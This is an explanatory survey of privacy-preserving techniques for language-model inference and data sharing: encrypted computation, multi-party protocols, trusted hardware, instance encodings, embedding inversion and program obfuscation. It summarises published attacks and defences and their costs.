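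Recent encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which allows only a fixed number of successive multiplications before the ciphertext needs refreshing. The refresh, called bootstrapping, is by far the slowest operation. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a set-up in which a ciphertext supports 13 successive multiplications after each bootstrap. One bootstrap takes 0.37 seconds on an Nvidia H100 AI chip, roughly a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

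Choosing the next token also takes a lot of computation. A normal server finds the highest score and fetches that token's embedding. When the choice must stay hidden from the server, the server has to process every entry in the vocabulary, because skipping any of them would reveal something about the choice.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose a user wants to hide the number 25, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The user picks a random number, say 83, and sends it to computer A. The user then sends 42 to computer B, because 83 + 42 = 125, which ends in 25. Each computer's number looks random and is compatible with every possible secret.

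If the user shares a second number, 30, as 51 and 79, each computer can add its own shares without contacting the other. A gets 34 and B gets 21, which add up to 55, the correct sum. Multiplication is harder because the product (83 + 42) × (51 + 79) contains the term 83 × 79, and A holds the 83 while B holds the 79. The computers must exchange messages, masking their shares with random numbers prepared in advance so that neither learns the other's. A non-linear function can take many such exchanges, and the computers may spend much of their time waiting for the network. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) calls softmax and GELU "notoriously expensive" under both multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption.

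The two computers may belong to the user and the provider, or to separate organisations that promise not to collude. If those organisations do collude, they can add their shares together and read everything.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment computes on unencrypted data and relies on the chip to keep other people from accessing it. The processor prevents all other software, including the operating system and the administrator's tools, from accessing the protected program's memory. It also encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor.

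Isolation is of little use if the owner of the data can't tell a real sealed machine from an imitation. The processor therefore provides attestation, a signed report that gives its security state and a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. An AI company that rents servers in a data centre it does not fully trust can send its weights there encrypted, check the attestation report, and release the decryption key only if the report shows the right software on a genuine chip. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the website of a research project on breaking these systems, notes that Intel, AMD and Nvidia all now sell server hardware of this kind, which can protect an entire virtual machine or GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models). The industry calls the practice confidential computing.

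### What each technique hides, and from whom

The cloud operator, which owns the machines, is often a different company from the provider, which runs the model on them. A technique can protect a secret from one but not the other.

| Technique | Does it hide the user's input from the provider? | Does it hide the weights from the cloud operator? | Does it hide the weights from the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
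| Homomorphic encryption, as usually built | Yes | No | Yes, except for what the answers reveal |
| Multi-party computation between user and provider | Yes | No, if the provider rents its machine | Yes, with the same exception, if the user follows the protocol |
| Multi-party computation among several servers | Yes, unless the servers collude | Yes, unless the servers collude | Yes, with the same exception |
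| Trusted execution environment | Only if the attested software keeps it from the provider | Yes, if the hardware withstands attack | Yes, with the same exception |

Homomorphic encryption mainly protects the customer's data. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the customer holds the only key and the server stores the weights unencrypted, so a thief who breaks into the server can copy the whole model. A provider worried about theft by its cloud operator would get more protection from a trusted execution environment.

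### Encrypted answers still reveal the model

Encrypted inference does not necessarily stop a user from copying the model, although companies sometimes present it as protection for the model as well as for the user's data. It keeps the weight file away from the user, but so does an ordinary API. The standard definition of multi-party computation, as given in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), requires that no party learn anything about another's inputs beyond what the output reveals. Model extraction uses only the output, so a protocol can fully satisfy this definition without preventing extraction.

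Like an encrypted connection, homomorphic encryption would not protect the lender whose model was reverse engineered with three queries. It would also remove one of the lender's defences, because the lender could still count the queries but could no longer read them to check for suspicious patterns.

Some encrypted systems reveal more of the model to the user than an ordinary API does. Earlier systems avoided choosing each token under encryption by sending the encrypted logits for the whole vocabulary to the user's computer, which decrypted them, picked a token, and sent back its encrypted embedding. The user therefore saw every logit at every step and needed the model's table of token embeddings, which is part of its weights. That table holds nearly a third of the about 124 million weights in GPT-2 small, an openly available model from 2019. Kanpak and Unat keep the choice of token on the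 server and return only the finished text. They found that the older arrangement saves only 2.2% of server time, so a provider that wants to protect its model has little reason to use it.

Users can learn still more by cheating. Many two-party protocols use homomorphic encryption for linear layers and other multi-party methods for non-linear ones. Most assume that both sides are "semi-honest", meaning they follow every step but may study whatever they receive. Ryan Lehmkuhl, Pratyush Mishra, Akshayaram Srinivasan and Raluca Ada Popa showed in *Muse* (2021) that this assumption is dangerous when the user is a stranger. Between layers, the user holds one share of each intermediate value and the provider holds the other. If the value is 25 and the user's share is 42, a user who submits 52 instead changes the value to 35. The provider can't detect the change because 52 looks as random as 42.

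This lets the user change numbers in the middle of the network, which an ordinary customer can't do. Suppose the user raises one value entering the last layer by 10 and compares the outputs with those of an unaltered run. Each output changes by 10 times the weight that connects it to that value. Repeating this for every value reveals the whole layer, and the user can then work backwards through the network. Lehmkuhl and colleagues recovered weights this way with far fewer queries than the best attacks that used only normal inputs and outputs.

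Their protocol, also called Muse, attaches authentication tags to the user's shares, so that an altered share fails a check much as an altered reasoning block does. *SEEK* (2022) presented another extraction attack on protocols that mix the two kinds of cryptography, while *Fusion* (2022) addressed cheating by the server. Protocols still assume semi-honest parties because checking every step takes time. *FuseFSS* (2026), a protocol for two servers, is proven secure only for such parties. This assumption is easier to defend when the parties are two known companies than when one of them can be anyone with an account. Fully homomorphic systems avoid extraction through altered shares, since the server does all the computation and the user never holds a share of an intermediate value.

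### The cost in time and traffic

Encrypted inference is still thousands of times slower than normal inference. *Cerium* (2025) reported that one Nvidia B200 took 241 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, under homomorphic encryption. This was about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds it took without encryption. The encrypted computation included 5,890 bootstraps. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length on a single H100, an older chip. It used a different encrypted version of the model and software that automatically plans how to divide the work among GPUs.

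Those times cover only reading the prompt. Generating text takes much longer, because the model must repeat most of its computation for every new token.

| Source | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 1 B200 / 8 B200s | 241 s / 43 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 1 H100 / 8 H100s | 94.5 s / 25.3 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small reads its prompt | 1 H100 | 4,630 s |
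| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small writes one token | 1 H100 | 544 s |

Kanpak and Unat cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544, mainly by storing encrypted results for earlier tokens and by skipping bootstraps that could not affect the output. At that speed, 100 tokens would take about 15 hours, plus more than an hour for the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, they project 0.44 hours of bootstrapping per token with a context of only 32 tokens. Implementation evidently matters a great deal, since Kanpak and Unat's prompt step took 49 times as long as that of You and colleagues, although Kanpak and Unat used a model about 65 times smaller.

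Multi-party computation has also progressed slowly. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA, the first such system tested on a model with seven billion weights, needed about five minutes per token with three cooperating computers. Most later evaluations used much smaller models. The survey also notes that users can't adopt any of these methods alone, because the provider has to run the protocol.

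Traffic can matter as much as computing time, and the speeds reported for two systems are more realistic between data centres than for a person using a phone. *CipherGenome* (2026), a system for encrypted analysis of DNA sequences, reduced its traffic from 31.3 to 8.94 megabytes per token. It processed a window of 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds, compared with 1.33 seconds unprotected, but both sides of the exchange ran on the same pair of GPUs. Sending the window's traffic, about nine gigabytes, over a 100-megabit home connection would take 12 minutes. *FuseFSS* estimates its speed over long distances by assuming a link of 400 megabytes per second, 32 times faster than that connection.

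Trusted execution environments are much faster than the other two techniques, and in 2026 they are the only one of the three fast enough for everyday use with a commercial language model. The chip computes on unencrypted numbers at its usual speed, and most of the extra time goes into encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown on the H100 of a few percent for typical language-model queries and almost none for larger models. Older environments that exist only on the main processor are much slower for AI, so systems such as *SecureInfer* (2025) protect only part of a model and run the rest on an ordinary GPU.

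### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on this hardware. They put a device called an interposer between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through it. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. According to The Hacker News (2025), this device cost less than $1,000 to build from ordinary electronic parts.

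The attack exploits the way Intel and AMD encrypt memory. SC Media identifies the cause as AES-XTS, a deterministic encryption mode that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. Unlike the encryption of a reasoning block, it uses no fresh nonce for each write, so an observer can see when a value repeats. If a program handling a secret key writes one of a few predictable values at each step, the observer can learn to recognise each value's ciphertext and work out the key.

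The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that a program is running in a sealed environment. Nvidia's protected GPUs rely on the main processor for part of their security, and the researchers used the stolen keys to run AI workloads with no protection while still passing Nvidia's check. An AI company that relied on such a report would send its weights, and the key to decrypt them, to a machine whose operator could read both.

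AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the attack but offers no fix, because AMD had already excluded physical attacks from the protections it promises for its product. SC Media reports that Intel plans no fix either. Two similar attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier and targeted an older type of memory.

The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it leaves out the attacker many customers most want protection from. SecurityWeek explains that the attacker needs physical access to the server, which rules out remote hackers but not the cloud operator or a government that controls the building. A provider renting from a large cloud company may reasonably rely on its guards, cameras and contracts, and the hardware then still gives useful protection against remote attacks by intruders and dishonest administrators.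 A provider that has no reason to trust the building should not put its weights there based only on an attestation report.

Remote attacks have also succeeded. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, which defeated AMD's integrity protection with software alone in 2023. It also lists HyperTheft, which in 2024 extracted model weights that the hardware was supposed to hide, by tracking how encrypted memory changed.

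### What the 2026 lattice results mean for homomorphic encryption

The security of homomorphic encryption depends on certain mathematical problems staying hard, rather than on a chip resisting physical attack. In *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (2024), the cryptographer Nigel Smart observed that one such problem, learning with errors (LWE), underlies both homomorphic encryption and most of the algorithms NIST selected to withstand quantum computers. Mathematicians can restate LWE as a search for a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

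Plain LWE needs very large tables of random numbers. Practical schemes save space by adding structure, so that one polynomial with n coefficients replaces an n-by-n table. For n = 65,536, the size that CKKS language models typically use, they store 65,536 numbers instead of 4.3 billion. The structure might also help an attacker. According to a June post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026), attacks on ideal lattices, the simplest structured kind, have done so much damage that no expert would now recommend relying on them. The post gives the first fully homomorphic scheme as an example. Current schemes rest on a different problem, ring-LWE, but the proof usually offered for its hardness assumes that problems on ideal lattices are hard.

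On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some structured-lattice problems, including versions of ring-LWE. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found the algorithm. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier and published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on 30 November as well. The assessment gives the running time as n^O(log n) when the number of polynomials, called the rank, is fixed.

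That time grows slowly by the standards of cryptography. Ignoring constants, n^(log n) equals 2^((log₂ n)²). When n rises from 256 to 65,536, log₂ n doubles from 8 to 16, so the exponent quadruples from 64 to 256. For an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, the exponent would grow by a factor of 256. However, the constants are enormous. CIRG calls the computation needed to attack NIST's standards "galactic" and estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The group found no threat to the standards at present but expects the attack to improve.

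ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two NIST standards that CIRG examined, keep n at 256 and gain security by raising the rank. *Structured lattices and their applications to security* (2026) describes this as the main benefit of the module version of LWE. Most homomorphic schemes lack this benefit; CKKS, for instance, keeps the rank at one and raises n. The new algorithm's advantage over older attacks increases with n, so the growth of n in homomorphic encryption favours the algorithm. CIRG does not discuss homomorphic encryption, and NIST (2026) expressed confidence only in its own post-quantum standards, so neither assessment is evidence that CKKS is secure.

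The total computation the attack needs still grows with n, though more slowly than cryptographers had believed, so a larger n does not make the attack practical. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, writes that the algorithm gains its advantage only at "extremely large" values of n, in contrast to the 256 to 1,024 in the standards. CKKS's 65,536 is well above that range, but this alone does not show whether it is large enough for the algorithm to have an advantage. Ryan adds that an attack's success also depends strongly on the size of the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around (1,000 in the toy scheme). Homomorphic schemes need a very large modulus to leave room for growing errors. *Cachemir* (2026), another encrypted language-model system, uses one that is 1,763 bits long.

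A false alarm in 2024 suggests why the modulus matters. Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE that turned out to contain an error. Before the error was found, *The Paper*, a discussion on the OpenFHE software library's forum, noted that CKKS and two related schemes were closer to being within the algorithm's reach than Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. An improved version of Anthropic's algorithm might likewise threaten homomorphic encryption before it threatened the standards, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

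Ryan expects the consequences for the standards to take weeks or months to work out. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's work and run on ordinary computers, though they take only slightly less than exponential time. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use, but that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic's work found no better attack on unstructured lattices and strengthened the theory behind them, so they look safer, but using them would bring back the huge tables that structure was meant to avoid.

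If someone broke CKKS, users would suffer most. An attacker who had recorded their encrypted prompts and answers could decrypt them years later, even if the provider had since switched to another scheme. The provider's weights would be no more exposed than before, because the usual homomorphic system never encrypts them.

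## Encodings that leave data usable for learning or search

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but it makes a language model thousands of times slower. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to scramble data once so that ordinary software can train on it or search it at full speed. A hospital could then publish scrambled X-rays for anyone to learn from, and a law firm could rent a search service without revealing its documents.

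Scrambling each record in this way is called instance encoding. Software without a key can still learn to recognise pneumonia from the scrambled X-rays. Proper encryption would prevent this, although the designers of instance encoding often call it encryption.

### Why useful data is hard to hide

The general objection to these schemes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The encoding keeps whatever the learning software needs.
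2. The attacker sees the same encoding as the software.
3. So the attacker can often recover whatever the software can use.

An encoding must keep some information about the original data to be useful, though software may need very little of it. If a hospital replaced every X-ray with the word "pneumonia" or "healthy", nobody could recover the images. But the hospital would have had to make the diagnoses itself, and nobody could use the data to study anything else. An encoding meant for many future uses has to keep much more information.

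The attacker sees the same encoding whenever the owner publishes it or hands it to an untrusted server. A hospital could restrict access to the encoded files, but then the restriction would provide the protection, and it would protect the original files just as well.

The conclusion holds often, but not always, because software can sometimes use information without revealing it. With homomorphic encryption, for example, the server cannot read the result of its computation. But whoever trains a model on instance-encoded data, possibly the attacker, can read the model's answers.

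A secret key would help if the software had it and the attacker did not. In most of these schemes neither has it, so the software can learn only from information the encoding leaves exposed, which the attacker can also study. Adding noise is more promising because a learner draws on thousands of records, across which the noise averages out, while an attacker usually wants one particular record. Differential privacy relies on this difference. But an attacker who obtains many noisy versions of the same record can average out the noise too.

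### InstaHide

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, proposed an encoding for hospitals and others who want to train an image classifier together. It won second place in the 2020 Bell Labs Prize. In the version its designers used for a public challenge, the software encodes a private image in three steps:

- It picks one more private image at random, and four images from a large public collection.
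- It gives each of the six images a random weight, with the weights adding up to one, and adds the weighted images together pixel by pixel.
- It flips the sign of each pixel value at random. The values lie above and below zero, so a flip changes the colour.

The software also mixes the labels of the two private images using the same weights. It repeats the process with new random choices in every round of training, so the finished dataset contains many encodings of each image.

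Huang and colleagues called the mixing images and the pattern of flips a "one-time secret key". They argued that an attacker's search would grow exponentially with the number of images in each mixture, but did not claim that InstaHide was as strong as standard encryption such as RSA. The name suggests a one-time pad, which makes a message unreadable until the recipient removes the random key. With InstaHide, a model can learn from the encoded images without anyone removing the key, so those images must retain a great deal of information.

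Later that year, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) broke the scheme in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* They first took the absolute value of every pixel, which turns both 0.4 and −0.4 into 0.4 and makes the flips irrelevant. Huang and colleagues had themselves noted that random flips amount to keeping only the absolute value.

The attackers then trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contained the same private image. It was right 91% of the time, and by comparing every pair, they could group the encodings by image. They recovered most of the weights from the mixed labels. They could then treat each encoding as roughly a weighted sum of two unknown private images, plus noise from the public images. Each private image appeared in many of these sums, so the attackers could search for the set of private images that best fit them all.

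The public challenge contained 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, so each image appeared in about 100 mixtures. The attack took less than an hour and produced recognisable copies of all 100.

Mixing in more public images would not have helped. Carlini and colleagues found that more of them together look more like even, random noise, which is easier to average out. Releasing only one encoding of each image prevents the grouping, but they had another attack for that case, which requires knowing the public collection. With four images per mixture, it identified all three public images in 69% of cases, and subtracting them left a near-perfect copy of the private one.

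### What every instance encoding gives away

Carlini and colleagues also proved limits that apply to any instance encoding. They used a version of the indistinguishability test from cryptography in which an attacker picks two images with the same label, receives an encoding of one, and has to say which image was encoded.

Suppose software can learn from a set of encoded photographs to answer many independent yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person wears glasses or stands outdoors. The attacker trains a classifier for each question, runs them all on the unidentified encoding, and compares the results with the true answers for the two candidate photographs. With 20 evenly split questions, two random photographs have the same answers to all of them about once in a million times. The attacker can therefore identify the right photograph even if the classifiers make quite a few mistakes.

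An encoding designed for only one question could escape this attack. For such encodings, Carlini and colleagues proved that either an attacker can tell them apart or someone can extract a nearly perfect classifier from the encoding process. In the second case, the owner would already have the classifier that training was supposed to produce.

These theorems show that an encoding that supports accurate learning can't provide the privacy that encryption does. They don't show that an attacker can always reconstruct an unknown image, which is much harder than choosing between two known ones. A designer can still aim to prevent reconstruction, but has to show that the particular scheme does so.

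### NeuraCrypt and the secret key

*NeuraCrypt* (2021) uses one secret for the whole dataset. A hospital creates a neural network with random weights, keeps the weights secret, and publishes the network's output for each X-ray. The network encodes each image in patches, and the hospital shuffles the encoded patches differently for each image. Models trained on the encoded X-rays performed competitively with models trained on the originals. The designers acknowledged that passing their own tests did not prove the scheme was private, and they too published a challenge.

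Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved one of the two tasks in the NeuraCrypt challenge. Given 14,643 chest X-rays and their encodings in random order, they paired all of them correctly in under six hours on one machine. The encoder's design was public, so they created random encoders of their own and trained a network to judge whether an image patch and an encoded patch matched. The network was right up to 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Combining its judgements paired about 2% of the images correctly, which was enough to start working out the order of the patches. This improved the pairing to 50% and then to 100%.

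Matched pairs can also reveal the key. Each pair supplies about half a million known output values, and the secret network has roughly 30 million weights, so about 60 pairs are enough to determine it.

NeuraCrypt's designers replied that a real attacker would not already have the hospital's X-rays. Their other task gave the attacker only the encodings and X-rays from elsewhere, and nobody had solved it. The reply has some force, because someone with all the originals has little left to steal, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that their attack needs some known originals. But a patient can obtain their own scan, and an employee might obtain dozens. Because attackers can get some originals in ways like these, cryptographers require ciphers to withstand attackers who know some of the messages. Carlini and colleagues also argued that even a completely insecure scheme could pass the unsolved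 task, but the designers disputed this.

A key can therefore make an encoding harder to attack as long as every original stays secret. Carlini and colleagues found that the earlier limits on instance encodings also apply to keyed schemes once an attacker can get images of their choice encoded.

### Hiding prompts from the server

More recent schemes protect the prompts that people send to a rented language model. They hide the prompt's tokens or the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes for each token.

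Unprotected hidden states can reveal the prompt exactly. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models are injective, meaning that no two different texts produce the same representation. The text can be recovered even though many of a model's internal operations discard information. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that the models are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, but are invertible in practice if the input has to be real text.

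An attacker can also find the text quickly. In most language models, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point, so an attacker who has the state for every position can recover the tokens one at a time, trying each token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the state at that position. For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas testing every possible text would take 32,000³².

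*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) proposes that the user secretly renumber the vocabulary and give the server a model altered to match. Renumbering alone is a substitution cipher, in which each token always has the same substitute. An attacker who has the altered weights can try to match each substitute to an original token, so the scheme also transforms the weights and adds noise to them. *DeepInvert* (2026) attacks this general family of defences with a model trained to turn the disguised states back into tokens.

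*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* mixes together the hidden states of all the tokens in a batch. If H is the table of states and A is a secret random matrix, the server receives only U = AH. It can still multiply by the model's weights W, because (AH)W = A(HW), but only the holder of A can undo the mixing and read the result. The scheme's security depends on how much U reveals. If the states were purely random numbers, infinitely many combinations of A and H would produce the same U. But real text has patterns that an attacker might learn, so the designers tested the scheme against a model of about 60 million parameters trained to recover the original states.

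The secret transformations used to disguise data must also be new each time. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) examines disguised caches, which store intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to process the same text again. If the owner reuses the transformations and some text repeats, an attacker can work them out by algebra. Reusing a keystream exposes encrypted messages in a similar way.

### Text embeddings

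Text embeddings are used far more widely than any of these schemes. A search service stores an embedding of each document as a list of numbers and compares it with the embedding of the query, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Companies may keep the embeddings and delete the text, believing that the numbers capture the meaning but not the words. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major database vendors encrypt only disks and network connections, so the embeddings stay readable in memory and through the query interface.

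An embedding has ample room for the words of the text it encodes. A text of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains at most about 480 bits of information, while an embedding of 768 32-bit numbers occupies 24,576 bits.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how to recover text from its embedding. Their system, Vec2Text, guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and revises the guess to bring that embedding closer to the target. The attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial models.

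| Source | Embedding model | Text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base (open) | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General prompts, 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
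| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | Health-related prompts, 60–80 characters | 31.6% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | General prompts, 60–80 characters | 18.5% |

The newer models are not necessarily safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one guess at a time, while the best results in 2023 came from 50 rounds and several competing guesses. GTR-base was the most exposed model in the earlier tests but the least exposed in theirs. Health-related prompts may have been easier because many use set phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of...".

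The rate of exact recovery also understates the danger. In a test on short extracts from clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered only 26% of the extracts word for word but 89% of the patients' full names. The names were invented replacements for ones the hospital had removed. Long texts are much harder to recover in full, but even a few recovered words can reveal a patient's name and diagnosis.

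Stolen embeddings may not be safe even if the thief does not know which model produced them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a system that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. It learns from about a million embeddings of each kind, with no examples of the same text embedded by both models. This relies on different models arranging meanings in similar patterns. Training rewards translations that look like real embeddings of the known model, preserve the relations between texts, and return to the original embeddings when translated back.

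Jha and colleagues tested the translations in batches of 8,192 texts. Depending on the pair of models, the translated embedding was closest to the correct text's embedding for 82% to 100% of texts similar to the training data. On patient records, the rate was 100% for two models with similar embeddings, 8% to 14% for several other pairs, and 1% for one pair. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result. Not knowing the model therefore makes an attack less reliable, especially on specialised text, but does not prevent it.

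### Protecting embeddings without ruining the search

Embeddings are difficult to protect because a search service must be able to identify similar texts, and similarity reveals information about them. Morris and colleagues tried adding random noise. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) uses a small trained model to project embeddings into a different space, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tests a secret rotation. In *More Than You Expect!* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues attacked distance-comparison-preserving encryption, which scales embeddings and adds limited noise so that clearly closer texts stay closer.

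| Defence | Effect on the tested attack | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (Morris and colleagues) | Word overlap with the original falls to 13% of its previous level | Quality falls by 2% |
| Learned projection (*Transform Before You Query*) | Word overlap falls from 77 to about 18–22 out of 100 | Recall falls by about 1% |
| Secret rotation (*Ghost Vectors*) | Word overlap falls from 21 to 7 out of 100, but returns to 21 if the attacker finds the key | None, because rotation preserves distances |
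| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption at its strongest tested setting (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy in guessing the topics of news articles falls from 84.3% to 84.2% | The service finds 77% of the correct results |

Noise and learned projection have the best results in the table, but their tests were weaker. Morris and colleagues used an attack built for clean embeddings, so an attacker who trained on noisy ones might do better. Adding more noise sharply reduced search quality. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) also says that search stays effective only with minimal noise, and *SHARD* (2026) says that noise strong enough to provide a formal privacy guarantee greatly reduces usefulness.

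The test of the projection used Vec2Text. An attacker could instead try to learn a translation back to a familiar embedding space, as vec2vec does. *SHARD* notes that another 2025 attack, ALGEN, can align two embedding spaces from just a few known pairs.

Rotating embeddings changes their numbers but preserves the similarity between any two of them. For example, if two documents have the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a similarity of 24. A quarter turn changes the embeddings to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), and their similarity is still 24. Search therefore works as before, but anyone who has the key can reverse the rotation. *Ghost Vectors* points out that the key is often in the server's configuration files, where an intruder can read it.

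Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who watches which record numbers the server returns for each query and doesn't need the embeddings. Records that keep appearing together are probably about the same subject, so the attacker can group them and label the groups using a few records whose subjects are known. After 2,000 queries, and with the subjects of 1% of the records known, this method correctly labelled 84% of news articles in four categories and 47% of medical questions in 21 categories. Stronger encryption noise made the search less accurate but barely affected the grouping. The attack does not reveal the text, but the subject may be the sensitive part of a clinic's records.

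*Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) describes an encryption scheme that preserves the order of distances between a query and the documents but deliberately disturbs the distances between documents. This makes a stolen database harder to analyse. It may not stop Zhang and colleagues' attack, because the server still sees which records each query returns.

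### A test for new schemes

A privacy claim for any of these encodings should include:

- **A stated attacker.** The designers should say what the attacker sees, what they already know, and whether they can have data of their own encoded.
- **A stated secret.** They should say which facts must stay hidden and how close a guess has to be before it counts as a failure.
- **A proof or a surviving adaptive attack.** The proof must cover the stated attacker and secret. Without one, the scheme should have withstood serious attacks from people who knew exactly how it worked.

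NeuraCrypt's designers and critics could disagree about whether the scheme was broken because they had different attackers in mind. It also matters which information is meant to stay secret, since distance-preserving encryption may hide a document's words but still reveal its subject. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks could still re-identify at least 30% of users of defended face-recognition models that kept an accuracy of 80% or more. It argues that a defence should ideally work against every feasible attack, not just a particular one.

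Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, prove a minimum error for any attempt to reconstruct the data, even by an attacker who knows the encoder and what typical data looks like. Let λ measure how strongly each feature of the data survives in a slightly noisy encoding. Leaving aside what the attacker knows in advance, the average squared error cannot fall below the average of 1/λ. For two features with λ = 100 and λ = 1, the minimum is (0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.505. An earlier formula averaged the λ values before taking the reciprocal, which gave only 1/50.5, or about 0.02, and understated the protection that comes from nearly discarding a feature.

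The bound held against every attack that Hwang and colleagues tried on small images. For deep neural networks, it was often far below the error of real attacks, so it may understate how well a good encoder protects data. A reconstruction with a large average error can also be a serious leak, for instance if it gets most pixels wrong but still shows something sensitive. *Decoy* (2026) provides a bound on reconstruction error and an evaluation against attacks, but the bound assumes an idealised form of the encoding.

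How much evidence of security an encoding needs depends on whether the owner can withdraw the encoded data. The operator of a private search index can re-encode it when someone finds a weakness, which protects any data not yet stolen, so a good record against adaptive attacks may be enough. A hospital that publishes encoded X-rays cannot recall the copies, and Carlini and colleagues warn that an attack discovered a decade later would still expose the patients. They are right to insist on a proof of security for published medical data.

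## Hiding the inside of a model that users possess

A company that installs a model on its customers' phones, cars or servers cannot recall the copies, just as a hospital cannot recall encoded X-rays it has published. The company wants the model to run on the device without anyone being able to read it. Computer scientists were working on this problem for ordinary software long before neural networks ran on phones.

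### What an ideal obfuscator would hide

An obfuscator takes a program P and produces a new program, O(P), that computes the same function but is hard to understand. Under the strongest definition, O(P) must be a "virtual black box". Anyone who holds its code should be able to work out nothing beyond what they could learn by sending inputs to P and reading the outputs. Formally, for every efficient attacker A who reads O(P) and outputs 1 or 0, there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query P and outputs 1 almost as often:

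|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| ≈ 0.

With an obfuscator like this, a customer who held the file would learn no more than one with an API account.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001) that no obfuscator can fully hide the inside of every program. The proof uses contrived programs whose code reveals a secret however thoroughly it is scrambled. Two of these programs, C and D, contain the same two long random strings, α and β. C outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise. D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β.

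Someone who has obfuscated copies of both can feed C into D. The output is 1, because obfuscation has not changed what either program computes. Someone who can only query the two programs would have to guess α before C returned anything but 0, so they cannot distinguish C from a program that always returns 0. The code therefore reveals a fact that queries do not. Joining C and D into one program, with a switch to choose between them, gives a single program that no obfuscator can turn into a virtual black box. (Circuits, which take inputs of a fixed size, need a more elaborate construction.)

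Under common cryptographic assumptions, the result also covers obfuscators that only roughly preserve the function, and very simple kinds of computation. One of these is a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold units, which is similar to a neural network. But the theorem only rules out an obfuscator that works for every program. It leaves open whether someone could protect a particular image classifier, which does not contain a trap like the one in C and D.

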